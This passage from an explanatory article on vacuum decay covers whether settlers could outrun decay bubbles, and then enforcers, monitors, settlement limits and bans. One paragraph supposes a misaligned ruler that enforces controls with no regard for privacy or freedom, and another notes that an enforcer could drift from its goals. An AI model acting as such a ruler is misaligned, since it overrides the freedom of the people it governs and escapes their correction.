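Now suppose that settlers travel at a fraction β of the speed of light and that each dangerous galaxy waits a time T before starting its bubble. The expansion of space reduces how far a delayed bubble can travel, by a factor of

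s = e^(−T/T_H)

where T_H is the Hubble time, about 14 billion years. The bubble now destroys the other galaxy if

b ≤ s(1 − a/β)

If β is greater than s, the settlers outrun the bubbles. A galaxy a small distance d inside the edge of the settled region is in danger only from bubbles that start within a distance proportional to d. The expected number of such bubbles is proportional to N d^3, so the surviving galaxies lie in an outer layer whose thickness shrinks as N^(−1/3). If there were a thousand times as many bubbles, about a tenth as many galaxies would survive.

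If β is less than s, bubbles can overtake even the outermost settlers. For speeds close to that of light, the surviving share is roughly

(12/N) × e^(−N(s − β)/8)

| Expected number of bubbles (N) | Share that survives at the speed of light | Share that survives at 99% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.35% |
| 10,000 | 0.12% | 5 in a billion |

With 10,000 bubbles, a 1% reduction in speed cuts the number of surviving galaxies from about 24 million to about 100.

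If vacuum decay begins in dangerous galaxies only after a million years, settlers have to exceed 99.993% of the speed of light to outrun the bubbles. At that speed, each kilogram of ship carries 84 times the energy equivalent of its mass. Any stop to build new ships would lower the average speed. Outrunning the bubbles is therefore a poor safety plan, and even where it works, it saves only a small share of galaxies once there are many bubbles. *Destroying the universe* concludes that giving settlers complete freedom would be unwise if anyone could trigger vacuum decay.

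### Control, monitoring and limits

Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, suggests limiting each civilization to fewer resources than it would need to cause a disaster, while a more powerful enforcer holds enough to stop anyone who exceeds the limit. But a limit on energy might not prevent vacuum decay. In October 2026, Strumia added crossed electron beams to the 2023 paper as an alternative to muons, and these beams would carry only about as much energy as five litres of petrol. If they worked, an inspector would have to look for the accelerators instead of checking energy use.

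These machines could be easy or hard to find, depending on their length. With the plasma technology that Loeb envisages, each would be 50,000 km long. If builders could sustain electric fields at the limit that empty space allows, about 40 metres would be enough. The machine would then fit inside a large building, so inspectors would need access almost everywhere.

The enforcer could become corrupt, abandon its original goals or cause the disaster itself. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could preserve detailed goals far into the future without losing any information, and make very long-lived institutions possible. That would make the enforcer less likely to drift from its goals, but a badly chosen goal could last just as long. If many civilizations enforced the limit together, no single one would have so much power, but a few could secretly pool their resources.

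A misaligned ruler might enforce such controls more thoroughly than a benevolent one, because it would not care about anyone's privacy or freedom. People might be safer from this one hazard under its rule, though they could lose everything else they value.

Stone also describes a less intrusive system, in which every settlement contains a monitor that looks only for signs of a galaxy-wide danger and deletes everything else it sees. The monitor could only alert others. But if the builders had already succeeded, an alarm from 1,000 light years away would arrive at most an instant before the bubble. Monitors could prevent a disaster only if they spotted the preparations early and somebody nearby could intervene.

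Limiting the number of independent settlements would reduce the risk more directly, but having too few is dangerous as well. Ord imagines that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all planets. If survivors can resettle the lost planets, the risk of losing everything per century with n planets is about

0.1^n + n × 10^−6

The total risk is lowest with six planets, at seven in a million. With a million planets, it is about 63%, and the approximate formula no longer applies. The best number of planets depends entirely on the two assumed risks, but the example shows how both sides of the debate about settlement can be partly right. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that our species is more likely to survive if it spreads widely, which is true for local disasters.

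Strict limits would rule out most of the lives people could lead on other worlds. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* warns that excessive pessimism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Ord suggests compromises, such as settlements with simple technology or virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside. If aliens exist, however, staying small would leave them to decide whether anyone runs the dangerous experiments.

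Another possibility is a temporary ban. Yudkowsky asks whether more intelligent species would survive if they avoided all new physical situations until they had improved their own minds enough to reason without error. Such a ban in the past would have deprived humanity of radiation therapy and the Industrial Revolution. A superintelligent civilization could ban only giant accelerators and continue with nearly everything else. Even a thousand-year ban would put almost none of the reachable galaxies out of reach, but it would work only if every group able to build such an accelerator obeyed it.
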